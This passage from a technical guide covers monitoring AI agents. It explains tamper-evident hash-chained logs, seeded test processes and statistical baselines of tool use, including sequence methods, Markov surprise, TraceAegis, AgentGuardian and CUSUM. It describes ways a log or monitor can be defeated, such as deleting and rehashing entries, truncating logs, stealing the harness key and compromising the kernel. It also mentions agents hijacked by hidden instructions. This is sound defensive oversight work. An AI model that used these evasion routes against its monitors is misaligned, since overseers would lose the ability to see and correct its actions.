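Suppose someone deletes the email entry. The log now contains the edit, with hash 12, followed by the tests, with hash 60. To check the log, the supervisor recalculates the tests' hash using the edit's hash: 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 17. The stored hash is 60, so the log has changed.

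The chain alone doesn't reveal two other changes. If someone deletes the last entry, the tests, the remaining hashes of 12 and 32 are still correct. If someone deletes the email and replaces 60 with 17, the shortened log also passes every check. The supervisor can detect both changes by regularly saving the latest hash on another machine, because neither shortened log would contain the saved 60.

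Zhao and colleagues proved that no hash chain can reveal an entry that was never written. If the harness had never logged the email, the log would contain the edit and the tests, with hashes of 12 and 17, and would be identical to the log that someone shortened and recalculated. A saved hash wouldn't help in this case, because the chain would never have contained 60.

### Keys that change after every entry

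Schneier and Kelsey make recalculation much harder by adding a secret key. Each entry gets an authentication code that depends on the current hash and the current key. After writing the entry, the machine replaces the key *A*ⱼ with

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ)

and erases the old one. A trusted machine knows the starting key, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every code.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 3 finds only the key for the next entry. Reversing a hash function is impractical, so the intruder can't calculate the earlier keys. In the example, the intruder could delete the email and change 60 to 17 but couldn't produce a valid code for the altered entry, so the trusted machine would find the fault at the next check. The method also adds a closing entry when the log ends normally, so the trusted machine can recognize a log that someone has cut short.

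None of this protects entries written after the takeover because, as Schneier and Kelsey say, the attacker then controls what the machine writes. An agent's harness often runs under the same user account as the programs it starts. If the harness holds the key, those programs may be able to read it from the start of the session, before the log contains anything to protect. The collector should hold the key instead, under an account that the agent can't use.

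Machines can also record each other's latest hashes, an extension that Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice. An intruder who wanted to rewrite one machine's history without detection would also have to change the logs of the others. A hash lattice would suit a cluster in which each machine already has its own collector.

### Checking a log that someone else keeps

Sometimes the operator doesn't fully trust the machine that stores the log either, perhaps because another company runs it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this situation. Auditors challenge the log's keeper to prove that a particular event is still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before.

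In a simple hash chain, an auditor who wants to check an old entry against the latest hash has to work through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. Each hash covers the two below it, and the one at the top covers the whole log. To check one entry, the auditor needs about one additional hash for each level of the tree. The tree for a log of a million entries has about 20 levels, so the auditor needs about 20 hashes instead of up to a million.

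Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits a second, on hardware that is now old. A single agent should rarely produce more than 1,750 process events a second. A large build might produce file events faster than that, and the collector could then combine many of them into one entry.

These proofs are useful only if somebody requests them. An auditor who never saved an earlier hash has nothing to compare the current log with. It's a good idea to run the check automatically every day, so that it doesn't depend on somebody suspecting a problem.

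### Starting processes that should appear

A seeded test checks whether events reach the log at all, which a hash chain cannot show. The supervisor starts a known number of harmless processes on the agent's machine, each with a unique random marker in its arguments, and keeps the list of markers elsewhere. After a short wait, the supervisor counts how many markers have reached the receiving machine.

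Suppose that the collector misses each process independently with probability *p*. The chance that it misses none of *n* processes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get the 95% upper bound on *p* after a test without misses, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.99%, close to the 1% from the 3/*n* rule used earlier to test the matching. If the true miss rate were higher than about 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in the test would be less than 5%. A test with no misses therefore doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the supervisor would need to test about 3,000 processes without a miss.

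The bound rises with each miss.

| Misses among 300 processes | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The result applies only to the kinds of process in the test. If all 300 are shell commands that run for a second, the result doesn't cover processes that last three milliseconds, run in another container or start through a scheduler. If a supervisor divides the 300 equally among six kinds, there are only 50 of each, and the bound for each kind is about 6%. It's better to run 300 of each of the kinds that matter most.

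The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is often untrue. Event buffers tend to overflow when a machine is busy, and one overflow can drop many events at once. If the supervisor starts all 300 processes within a few seconds on an idle machine, the test may not cover any period when losses are likely. Spreading the processes over several days, including times when agents are compiling software, gives a much more realistic result.

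A small version of the test can run continuously. If one marked process starts every minute, the log should receive 1,440 records of them each day, and a day without a miss gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the miss rate for that kind of process. The test also improves on an ordinary heartbeat, because each event has to pass through the kernel hook, buffer, collector and network.

The supervisor can use the same processes to test the matching with the agent's log. If it starts them as children of the harness, they should appear as unexplained, because the harness has no entries for them. The people who review alerts should know that such tests happen but not when, so that the tests also measure whether anyone responds.

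### A compromised kernel or host

All of these checks assume that some part of the system is still trustworthy. If an intruder controls the kernel, the supervisor can no longer rely on the process listing, the eBPF events or any other record the machine produces afterward. An ordinary process list and a kernel list may agree because both are false. The log may include every seeded process but omit other events, and a hash chain may protect entries that were false when written.

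Records from the tool gateway and the network exit remain useful because they don't depend on that kernel. The host's records of a virtual machine's disk use and network traffic remain useful for the same reason. The process list that the host reads from the virtual machine's memory is less reliable, since the compromised kernel maintains that data. If the host is compromised too, the supervisor can't trust records from the host or from any virtual machine on it.

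Log entries copied to another machine before the compromise are still useful as evidence. The supervisor should find the latest time at which outside evidence supports the machine's own records, and treat everything after that time as unverified. The safest way to resume monitoring is to rebuild the machine from a trusted image, because a scan run on the compromised machine can't show that it is clean.

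## Building a baseline of normal tool use

A supervisor needs a baseline of normal tool use to notice the coding agent's unusual email in the earlier example. The email was fully logged, so matching two records and checking them for gaps would not flag it. Building a baseline means deciding which sessions to group together, what to record about them, and how to measure a new session's deviation from them.

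### Grouping sessions

A good default is a separate baseline for each agent version, tool set and kind of task. The version should cover the model, its settings and the harness, because any of these can change how an agent uses its tools.

Tool use can vary widely by task, model and reasoning mode, even with a single harness. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five sets of test tasks with two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Bash made up 50.5–87.8% of tool calls on one set of data tasks. On general-assistant tasks, Gemma with reasoning used a web-fetching tool for 42.3% of its calls. On software engineering tasks, Bash accounted for 21.0% of calls by Gemma with reasoning and 32.9% by Qwen without it. On a set of analytics tasks, switching off Gemma's reasoning raised its average number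 of tool-call rounds per task from 18.0 to 108.8.

A baseline pooled across agents hides the differences between them. Suppose a coding agent never fetches web pages, a research agent does so in 40% of its calls, and both make the same number of calls. Web fetches then make up 20% of the calls in the pooled baseline. If the coding agent suddenly starts fetching web pages in 20% of its calls, it matches the baseline exactly, while every normal session of either agent differs from the baseline by 20 percentage points.

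Pooling causes the same problem with arguments. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate policy for each agent and tool. In its example, an office assistant and an IT support agent both have a file-reading tool, but the assistant opens office documents and the support agent opens system configuration files. A merged policy would let the assistant read system configuration files too.

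Dividing sessions into narrower groups leaves fewer in each. If an operator has 600 sessions and divides them equally among three versions, two tool sets and ten kinds of task, each of the 60 groups has only ten. It's better to start with a few broad kinds of task, such as coding and research, and split one only if its parts clearly differ. To test this, the operator can measure how much tool frequencies differ between two kinds of task, and how much they differ between two random halves of one kind. If the differences are about equally large, one baseline is enough for both kinds.

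The supervisor should get the task type from a source outside the agent, such as the queue that assigned the work. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page might describe its new activity as research, and the supervisor would then compare that activity with the wrong baseline.

### Choosing what to record

No single feature covers every change in tool use. These invented entries describe a coding agent.

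| Feature | Normal value | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequencies | 40% reads, 35% edits, 20% tests, 5% shell | One harmful call through a common tool |
| Order | A test usually follows an edit | Harmful arguments in a normal sequence |
| Arguments | Edits stay in the project's folder | Harmful text written to a permitted file |
| Destinations | A package registry and a code host | An upload to a service in daily use |
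| Rate | Two to ten calls a minute | Harmful activity at a normal pace |
| Processes started by each tool | A test command starts a test program and four workers | Work done inside an existing process |

Tool names can be too coarse for a baseline. Yuan and colleagues' agents all had a Bash tool, but on one set of data tasks, Gemma without reasoning used it mostly for the text-search program grep (54.7% of its Bash commands), while Qwen ran Python in 37.2–38.5% of its commands. On the general-assistant tasks, in three of the four configurations, about a quarter of the Bash commands ran curl, which transfers data over the network. A baseline that counted only calls to the web tools would miss this traffic. The supervisor should therefore record the program as well as the tool, perhaps grouping rarely used programs into one category.

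*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that when an agent repeats a task, the sequence of tool names varies much less than the arguments. If so, a baseline can compare tool names exactly but needs broader categories for arguments. For example, it could record a file's folder and type instead of its full path, or a recipient's email domain instead of the full address.

Normal tool use also depends on the point in the session. In several of Yuan and colleagues' configurations, reading and searching made up 60–80% of tool calls in the first quarter of a task and almost none in the last. Only reading files is therefore normal at the start of such a task but unusual near the end. The mix of calls changed much less on general-assistant tasks. Because a session's length isn't known in advance, a live monitor could measure progress by counting calls since the start or the first edit.

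The supervisor should take destinations and processes from the independent record, so that calls missing from the agent's or harness's log don't affect them. Missing calls can still distort the other features. When calculating rates, the supervisor should exclude the time an agent spends waiting for a person's approval, because otherwise a slow reviewer would look like a change in the agent.

### Comparing short sequences

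A simple way to model the order of tool calls comes from research on ordinary programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls of programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. They noted which calls followed each other within a short window, and counted a mismatch whenever a new run contained a pair they had not recorded.

The method works the same way with tool calls. Suppose a normal session consists of eight calls: read, read, edit, test, read, edit, test, commit. (A commit saves a change to the project's history.) For each tool, the supervisor records which tools came next and which came two calls later.

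| Tool | Next call | Two calls later |
|---|---|---|
| read | read, edit | edit, test |
| edit | test | read, commit |
| test | read, commit | edit |
| commit | none | none |

In a new session, the agent swaps the last two calls and commits its change before testing it: read, read, edit, test, read, edit, commit, test. Tool frequencies are the same as before, so a baseline of frequencies would find no difference. The sequence method finds four mismatches:

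- commit comes two calls after read;
- commit comes directly after edit;
- test comes two calls after edit;
- test comes directly after commit.

The number of pairs to check is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2), where *L* is the number of calls and *k* is how many calls ahead the method looks. Here *L* is 8 and *k* is 2, which gives 13 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/13, or 31%.

Forrest and colleagues built their sendmail database from 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. When they compared sequences of 11 calls with this database, three kinds of attack on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. Ordinary runs of ten other commands had rates between 4.7% and 38.0%. A harmless program can therefore look worse than an attack if the supervisor uses another program's baseline, which is a further reason to keep groups of sessions separate.

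The method relies on programs making system calls at fixed places in their code, so that the same short sequences recur. Agents' tool calls vary more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical questions and found 2.3–4.2 different action sequences in every ten runs. Agents also make far fewer tool calls than programs make system calls, so a supervisor should use short windows. With 20 tools, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three calls but 64 million of six, and most harmless sequences of six would be missing from any realistic baseline.

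### Counting transitions

The sequence method treats a pair that occurred once the same as a pair that occurred a thousand times. Forrest and colleagues suggest using a Markov chain instead, which would account for frequency. The simplest Markov chain gives the probability of each possible next call based only on the current one.

Suppose the supervisor has recorded 100 calls that came directly after a read. Of these, 60 were edits, 30 were reads and 10 were tests, and none were shell or network calls. Dividing each count by 100 would give a network call a probability of zero, as if it could never follow a read. To avoid this, the supervisor adds one to each of the five counts, which raises the total to 105.

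| Next call | Observed | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 60 | 61/105 = 58.1% | 0.8 bits |
| read | 30 | 31/105 = 29.5% | 1.8 bits |
| test | 10 | 11/105 = 10.5% | 3.3 bits |
| shell | 0 | 1/105 = 1.0% | 6.7 bits |
| network | 0 | 1/105 = 1.0% | 6.7 bits |

The surprise of a call with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. A call with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and each further bit halves the probability. The supervisor can add up these values over a session, or divide the sum by the number of calls to compare sessions of different lengths.

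The 1% probability of a network call is partly an effect of the method. If the supervisor had recorded 1,000 calls after a read and still found no network call, the probability would be 1/1,005 and the surprise 10.0 bits. The same call would look more unusual only because the baseline was larger. Scores from small and large baselines are therefore not directly comparable, and a supervisor shouldn't quote 1/105 as the rate at which the agent makes network calls.

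A model that uses only the current call also takes no account of earlier ones. If an agent reads a confidential file, makes three ordinary edits and then contacts a server, the file read doesn't affect how the model assesses the server contact. With five tools, using the last two calls instead of one would increase the number of transitions from 25 to 125 and require correspondingly more data. The supervisor can instead use broader states, such as "has read confidential data". *ProbGuard* (2025) builds Markov chains over abstract states of this kind, though its experiments involve self-driving vehicles and household-style agents that act in an environment.

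*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a separate Markov model for each category of task. It detected 94.7% of unsafe sessions and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. The best language-model judge in the comparison detected 57.9% and flagged 47.1%. These percentages suggest a small test, with perhaps 38 unsafe and 34 safe sessions. The comparison also doesn't show how much the separate categories contributed, because the judges work in an entirely different way.

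### Rare does not mean harmful

A transition model assigns 6.7 bits of surprisal to a network call that follows a read, whether the agent is downloading documentation or uploading a password file. It assigns only 0.8 bits to an edit, even one that copies a password into a public document.

Surprise measures only how rare an action is in normal sessions. Whether the action is evidence of harm also depends on how common it is in harmful sessions. If 20% of harmful sessions had a network call after a read, compared with about 1% of normal ones, the call would be about 20 times as likely in a harmful session as in a normal one. If the call were equally rare in both, it would not be evidence of harm. A baseline built only from normal sessions can't distinguish these two cases.

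Harmless faults can produce very unusual behaviour. Forrest and colleagues tested a configuration mistake in which two email accounts forwarded messages to each other in an endless loop. The loop's mismatch rate was 2.3%, well above the 0.3% of one successful attack. In Yuan and colleagues' analytics tasks, Gemma without reasoning made 2,757 attempts to edit files, 95.4% of which failed, and its longest run had 786 rounds of tool calls. An operator would want to know about such a loop so they could repair the fault, but would not want it reported as an attack.

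### TraceAegis

A supervisor that checks one transition at a time can miss a call that doesn't fit the task. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns rules for larger pieces of a workflow, including what information should lead to each action. One of its test agents takes a patient's symptoms, looks up the accepted keywords, gets a list of recommended hospital departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis derives its rules from normal sessions in four steps.

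1. It assigns each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in any session. If orthopedics comes third and psychiatry fourth in one session, and the reverse in another, both belong on the third level. The algorithm then lowers levels until they are consistent across all sessions.
2. It splits each session into units with one tool per level. A visit to both departments becomes two units: keywords, recommendation, orthopedics; and keywords, recommendation, psychiatry.
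3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as that knee pain leads to orthopedics.
4. The language model merges rules for the same sequence of tools, so that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics.

When a new session arrives, TraceAegis checks whether all its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model compares the session with the rules about content. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but fails the content check.

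Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had a new and malicious sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. Results varied with the language model that wrote and checked the rules, and the best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with the share of abnormal sessions found, and has a maximum of 1. Without TraceAegis's rules, the same two models scored 0.850 and 0.648.

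The published precision and accuracy for the clinic imply that the test included about 300 normal sessions and that TraceAegis flagged about ten of them, or 3%. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of sessions are abnormal.

In the purchasing data, TraceAegis found steps in the wrong order more easily than wrong content. With every language model tested, it detected all 150 sessions with new sequences of steps. Of the 150 sessions with familiar sequences but wrong content, it detected 130 with the strongest models and only 64 with the weakest. The clinic data showed no such gap, and with four of the five models TraceAegis detected slightly more of the sessions with wrong content.

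Both the levels and the content rules contributed to the clinic results. Removing the levels reduced F1 from 0.965 to 0.756 with one model and from 0.948 to 0.499 with another. Removing the content rules reduced F1 by about 0.06 with either model.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 sessions in which testers had deliberately disturbed the workflow. This is a detection rate of 94.3%, though they call it accuracy, and they give no false-positive rate for this test.

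The method suits all three agents because they follow a largely fixed workflow. But a coding agent often returns to an earlier tool. If it reads a file, edits it, runs a test and then reads again, the published algorithm would lower all three tools to the same level. Each unit would then consist of a single tool, and the rules would contain no information about order. Short sequences or transitions are a better choice for such an agent.

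### The value of content

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured more directly how much arguments and results contribute to detecting attacks. The main data set contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, from 80 tasks. In most attacked sessions, the attack altered both the arguments of a tool call and its result.

One set of features included the tool names, the length of each result and a hash of the arguments, but not the text of the arguments or results. The hash shows only whether two calls have identical arguments. The other set represented the text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

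Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On tasks absent from the training data, the same type of neural network reached 0.640 without content and 0.891 with it. A simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 with content, so the choice of features mattered more than the sophistication of the model.

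Detectors score higher when the training and test data share tasks. With a random split of the sessions, AUROC rose by 25.8 percentage points to 0.898 without content, and by 10.1 points to 0.992 with it. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can appear to recognize attacks when it has learned to recognize the tasks in its training data. Tests of a baseline should therefore keep whole tasks out of the training data. Tools missing from the training data cause further problems and can even reverse the ranking of detectors, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026).

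Zavrak's figures don't show how well a baseline of normal sessions alone would work, because the detectors were trained on labelled attacks. The score without content was also low partly because the attacks mostly changed the content of calls rather than the choice of tools. A coding agent that suddenly sends an email would be much easier to detect from tool names alone.

The score with content may be too high because the harmless sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted a single model. A detector could therefore have learned that model's writing style. Detection was also poor when an attacker changed only the arguments. In one run, the detector found 36.8% of these 57 sessions, probably because replacing one file path or identifier changes the text very little. Exact rules about permitted paths and recipients should work better against these attacks.

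Recording content reduces privacy. The keyed fingerprints suggested earlier can show that two arguments are equal, but not that they are similar. Recording categories such as the folder, file type and email domain preserves some of the useful information without storing whole documents.

### How many sessions are enough

A baseline needs enough sessions to include uncommon but legitimate behaviour. If a legitimate sequence of tool calls occurs in 2% of sessions, the probability that it never appears in 60 independent sessions is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. After 150 sessions, the probability falls to about 5%. If the agent has 20 such sequences, about six will be missing from a 60-session baseline, and each will look new when it first occurs.

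The best check is to plot how many new sequences each additional session contributes. An invented coding agent might produce these figures.

| Sessions | New three-call sequences | New sequences per session | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 140 | 2.80 | 48 |
| 51–100 | 32 | 0.64 | 19 |
| 101–150 | 11 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 0.12 | 5 |

The curve is flattening, but five of the last 50 sessions still contained something new. If the supervisor stopped here and treated every new sequence as suspicious, about 10% of harmless sessions would need an explanation. If the curve doesn't flatten, the sequences are probably too long or the group contains several kinds of task. A sudden rise after a flat stretch suggests the agent has started a new kind of work.

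Forrest and colleagues found almost no new patterns in sendmail after about 3,000 system calls. But they had written the test messages themselves and added new patterns to the database as they went, so the result shows only that they had covered the variations they thought of. They wanted to repeat the study on a regularly used mail server. A supervisor can collect real sessions and add test tasks for uncommon situations, such as failed installations or end-of-month reports.

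Each test task is also worth running about ten times, since the same task can lead to several action sequences. The baseline still needs a variety of tasks, because two hundred runs of one task could produce a flat curve and a baseline that fits no other task.

Too little data can also make a baseline too permissive. AgentGuardian groups similar arguments and turns each group into a text pattern. Its pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text when built from ten example sessions, but was much more restrictive when built from 60. A flat curve of new sequences wouldn't reveal this problem, so the supervisor should also test whether the baseline rejects clearly wrong arguments.

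### Learned and declared baselines

An operator can also declare what is normal by listing the permitted tools, the child processes each tool may start and the destinations it may contact. The short lists of expected child processes used earlier in reconciliation are one example. A declared baseline works from the first session, and a person can read it and see why a call broke a rule. Because it isn't learned from past sessions, harmful behaviour in them can't become part of the baseline.

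A declared list is hard to write. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends trips, whose operator would have to name every possible destination. A declared list also does little to limit how often an agent uses each tool. If it permits both reading files and sending email, an agent that normally sends one email a week could send 500 without breaking a rule. A learned baseline includes these frequencies, but only as they occurred in the observed data.

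AgentGuardian combines the two approaches by learning rules that people can read and edit. It records which tool may follow which, what the arguments may look like, and limits on times and lengths. Abaev and colleagues built policies for two applications from 60 sessions each, then tested them on 80 harmless sessions and 20 with misleading or malicious inputs. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly rejected eight of the 80. Four had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed legitimate workflows that the policies didn't include. It also flagged six other harmless requests because the agent's model had invented a file name or chosen an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count these six separately, but someone reviewing the alerts would have to check all 14, or 17.5% of the harmless sessions.

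The example policy published by Abaev and colleagues shows why people should review learned rules. It permits file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, presumably because the earliest and latest example sessions fell at those times. An employee who works until 20:30 would break it. They describe the policy as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI", but the printed pattern has a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could read text files in other folders. A reviewer could correct both faults in a few minutes.

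It therefore makes sense to declare firm limits and learn the rest of the baseline. For the coding agent, the operator might declare that it may use the read, edit, test and commit tools, start only approved programs, and contact only the package registry and the code host. Sending an email would break these limits, however much data the learned baseline had. Within the limits, learned frequencies and sequences can show that the agent has begun committing changes before testing them. If the operator drafts the list from early sessions, a person should approve each entry, because a tool call that happened once isn't necessarily one the operator wants to permit.

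## Comparing new sessions with the baseline

A supervisor can use a baseline to find individual sessions that differ from normal and to check whether the agent's overall behaviour has changed. These tasks need different methods. If a coding agent sends an email in one session out of 1,000, that session is unusual, but the agent's average tool use hardly changes. If a software update makes the agent run slightly fewer tests in every session, no single session looks unusual, even though the change may matter more than the email.

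### Scoring one session

The average surprise per call from a transition model can serve as a session's score. If normal calls average 1.5 bits, a ten-call session with one 6.7-bit network call averages about 2.0 bits.

However, an average of 2.0 bits is stronger evidence of a difference in a long session than in a short one, because random variation partly cancels out over many calls. The supervisor can account for this with the score

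*z* = (*T* − *nμ*) / (*σ*√*n*),

where *T* is the session's total surprise, *n* is its number of calls, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the surprise of one normal call. If *μ* and *σ* are both 1.5 bits, an average of 2.0 bits gives a *z* of 1.1 in a session of ten calls and 4.7 in a session of 200.

The formula assumes that calls are independent. An agent that retries a failing command makes many similar calls in a row, so real scores vary more than the formula predicts. The supervisor should therefore compare *z* with its values in past sessions, not with a standard statistical table.

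Any average can also miss a brief event. One network call in a session of 100 calls raises the average only from 1.50 to 1.55 bits. To find such events, the supervisor can record the highest average in any ten consecutive calls. Short and long sessions need separate limits for this measure, because long sessions have more chances to score high by luck. If a harmless stretch of ten calls exceeds some limit 1% of the time, a harmless session with ten separate stretches has about a 10% chance of exceeding it at least once, and one with 50 has about a 40% chance.

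### Fixing the threshold in advance

A session raises an alert if its score reaches a threshold. The supervisor should build the baseline from one set of sessions, choose the threshold with a second and test it on a third. The baseline contains every sequence from the sessions used to build it, so those sessions score too low to be used for choosing the threshold. A supervisor who adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results will overestimate how well it works on new sessions.

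Suppose the supervisor sets aside 500 sessions presumed harmless and places the threshold at the fifth-highest score. This should flag about 1% of harmless sessions, but an estimate based on only five sessions is imprecise, and the true rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2%. For an operator with 1,000 harmless sessions a day, that is 3 to 20 false alerts daily. Someone should also read the highest-scoring sessions in the set, because a harmful one among them would push the threshold too high.

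### Measuring the distance between two periods

To check whether the agent as a whole has changed, the supervisor can compare its tool frequencies over a recent period with those in the baseline. Jensen–Shannon divergence reduces the difference to one number. Let *p* be a tool's share of calls in the baseline, *q* its share in the recent period, and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

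where Σ means adding up the values for all tools, and a tool with a share of zero contributes zero to that sum. The result is 0 if the two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common.

The coding agent's baseline in the earlier example was 40% reads, 35% edits, 20% tests and 5% shell calls. Suppose in a recent week the agent used the shell more and began making network calls.

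| Tool | Baseline | Recent week | Average | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.005 |
| edit | 35% | 25% | 30% | 0.006 |
| test | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| shell | 5% | 15% | 10% | 0.019 |
| network | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0.050 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |

Reads, edits, shell calls and network calls each changed by ten percentage points, but the new tool accounts for more than half of the total, which is usually what a supervisor wants. A related measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is awkward for this purpose because it can become infinite when a tool is missing from the baseline.

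Whether a divergence of 0.080 is large depends on the number of calls. Even if nothing has changed, 20 calls drawn at random from this baseline would diverge from it by about 0.03 on average. For 1,000 calls, the average would be about 0.0005. A value of 0.080 is therefore unremarkable for one short session but very large for a week's work. The best comparison is with ordinary past weeks. If each of those weeks diverged from the baseline by 0.002 to 0.010, a week at 0.080 needs an explanation.

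One long session can distort the frequencies. A run of nearly 800 tool-call rounds, like the longest in Yuan and colleagues' tests, could outweigh dozens of normal sessions. Calculating frequencies for each session and then averaging them gives every session the same weight.

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a broader index with 12 measures. Three of them cover tool use: a chi-squared statistic for tool frequencies, Kullback–Leibler divergence for arguments, and Levenshtein distance for the order of calls. Levenshtein distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, if an agent usually commits its change just after the last test but this time commits just before it, the distance is 2. Tool use has a weight of only 0.25 in the index, so stable results on the other measures could mask a large change in tool use. Keeping the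 measures separate lets a supervisor see which behaviour changed.

### Adding up small changes

A small, lasting change may never be large enough to stand out in any one day or week. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. After each observation, the supervisor calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

and raises an alarm if *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Here *x* is the observation's distance above the baseline mean, in standard deviations. Subtracting *k* each time makes *S* tend to fall back to 0 as long as nothing has changed.

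In this invented example, the shell's share of an agent's calls has a mean of 5% and a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. From day 3, the share is about one standard deviation higher. The test uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.

| Day | Shell calls | *x* | Previous *S* + *x* − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.7% | −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0 |
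| 3 | 6.3% | 1.3 | 0 + 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 1.9 | 1.1 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 2.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 2.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6.1% | 1.1 | 3.5 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 4.1 | 4.1, alarm |

No single day reached two standard deviations above the mean. *S* was last at 0 on day 2, so the change probably began on day 3. The supervisor can look for the cause by checking what the operator updated around then.

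SAS, a statistics software company, publishes the average number of observations before an alarm for many values of *k* and *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the test detects a rise of one standard deviation after an average of 8.38 observations. If nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about every 335 observations. A limit on single observations with the same false-alarm rate would be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean and would take about 25 observations to detect the same rise.

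To detect falls as well as rises, the supervisor keeps a second sum with −*x* in place of *x*. This doubles the number of false alarms, to about one every 168 observations, a figure also commonly given for these settings. The second sum is usually worth adding because an agent that stops running tests is as much of a concern as one that starts using the shell.

The choice of *h* sets the balance between speed and false alarms. These are SAS's averages for a two-sided test with *k* = 0.5.

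| *h* | Observations between false alarms | To detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | To detect a shift of 1 | To detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising *h* from 4 to 5 looks worthwhile for most agents, because it makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two observations.

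The value of *k* determines the size of change that the test detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the shift that the supervisor wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. In SAS's figures, *k* = 0.25 with *h* = 8 and *k* = 1 with *h* = 2.5 both give a false alarm about every 360 observations. The smaller *k* detects a shift of half a standard deviation after 29 observations on average, compared with 68 for the larger *k*, but it takes 5.2 observations to detect a shift of two standard deviations, compared with 3.3.

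An observation can be a day, a session or a batch of sessions, and this choice affects the workload as much as *h* does. With *h* = 4, a test for both increases and decreases gives a false alarm about every five and a half months if each observation is a day, but every three or four days if each is a session and there are 50 sessions a day. Running a separate test for each tool also multiplies the false alarms. With 20 tools and one observation a day, there would be a false alarm about every eight days at *h* = 4 and every 64 days at *h* = 6 if the tests were independent.

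All these averages assume independent observations that follow a normal distribution. According to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, the international standard on cumulative-sum charts treats dependence between successive observations, outliers and event counts as special cases. Tool calls can involve all three. An agent may work on one large project for a week, so each day resembles the last, and a single runaway session can produce an *x* of 5 and trigger an immediate alarm. Capping *x* at 3 prevents that alarm, and the session's own score should still flag the session. Before relying on published averages, the supervisor should run the test on several months of past data and count the alarms.

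### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are usually rare, and this limits how far anyone can trust an alert. Let *π* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *R* the recall (the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags) and *F* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

The numerator counts true alerts, and the denominator counts all alerts. If *π* is small, there are so many harmless sessions that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

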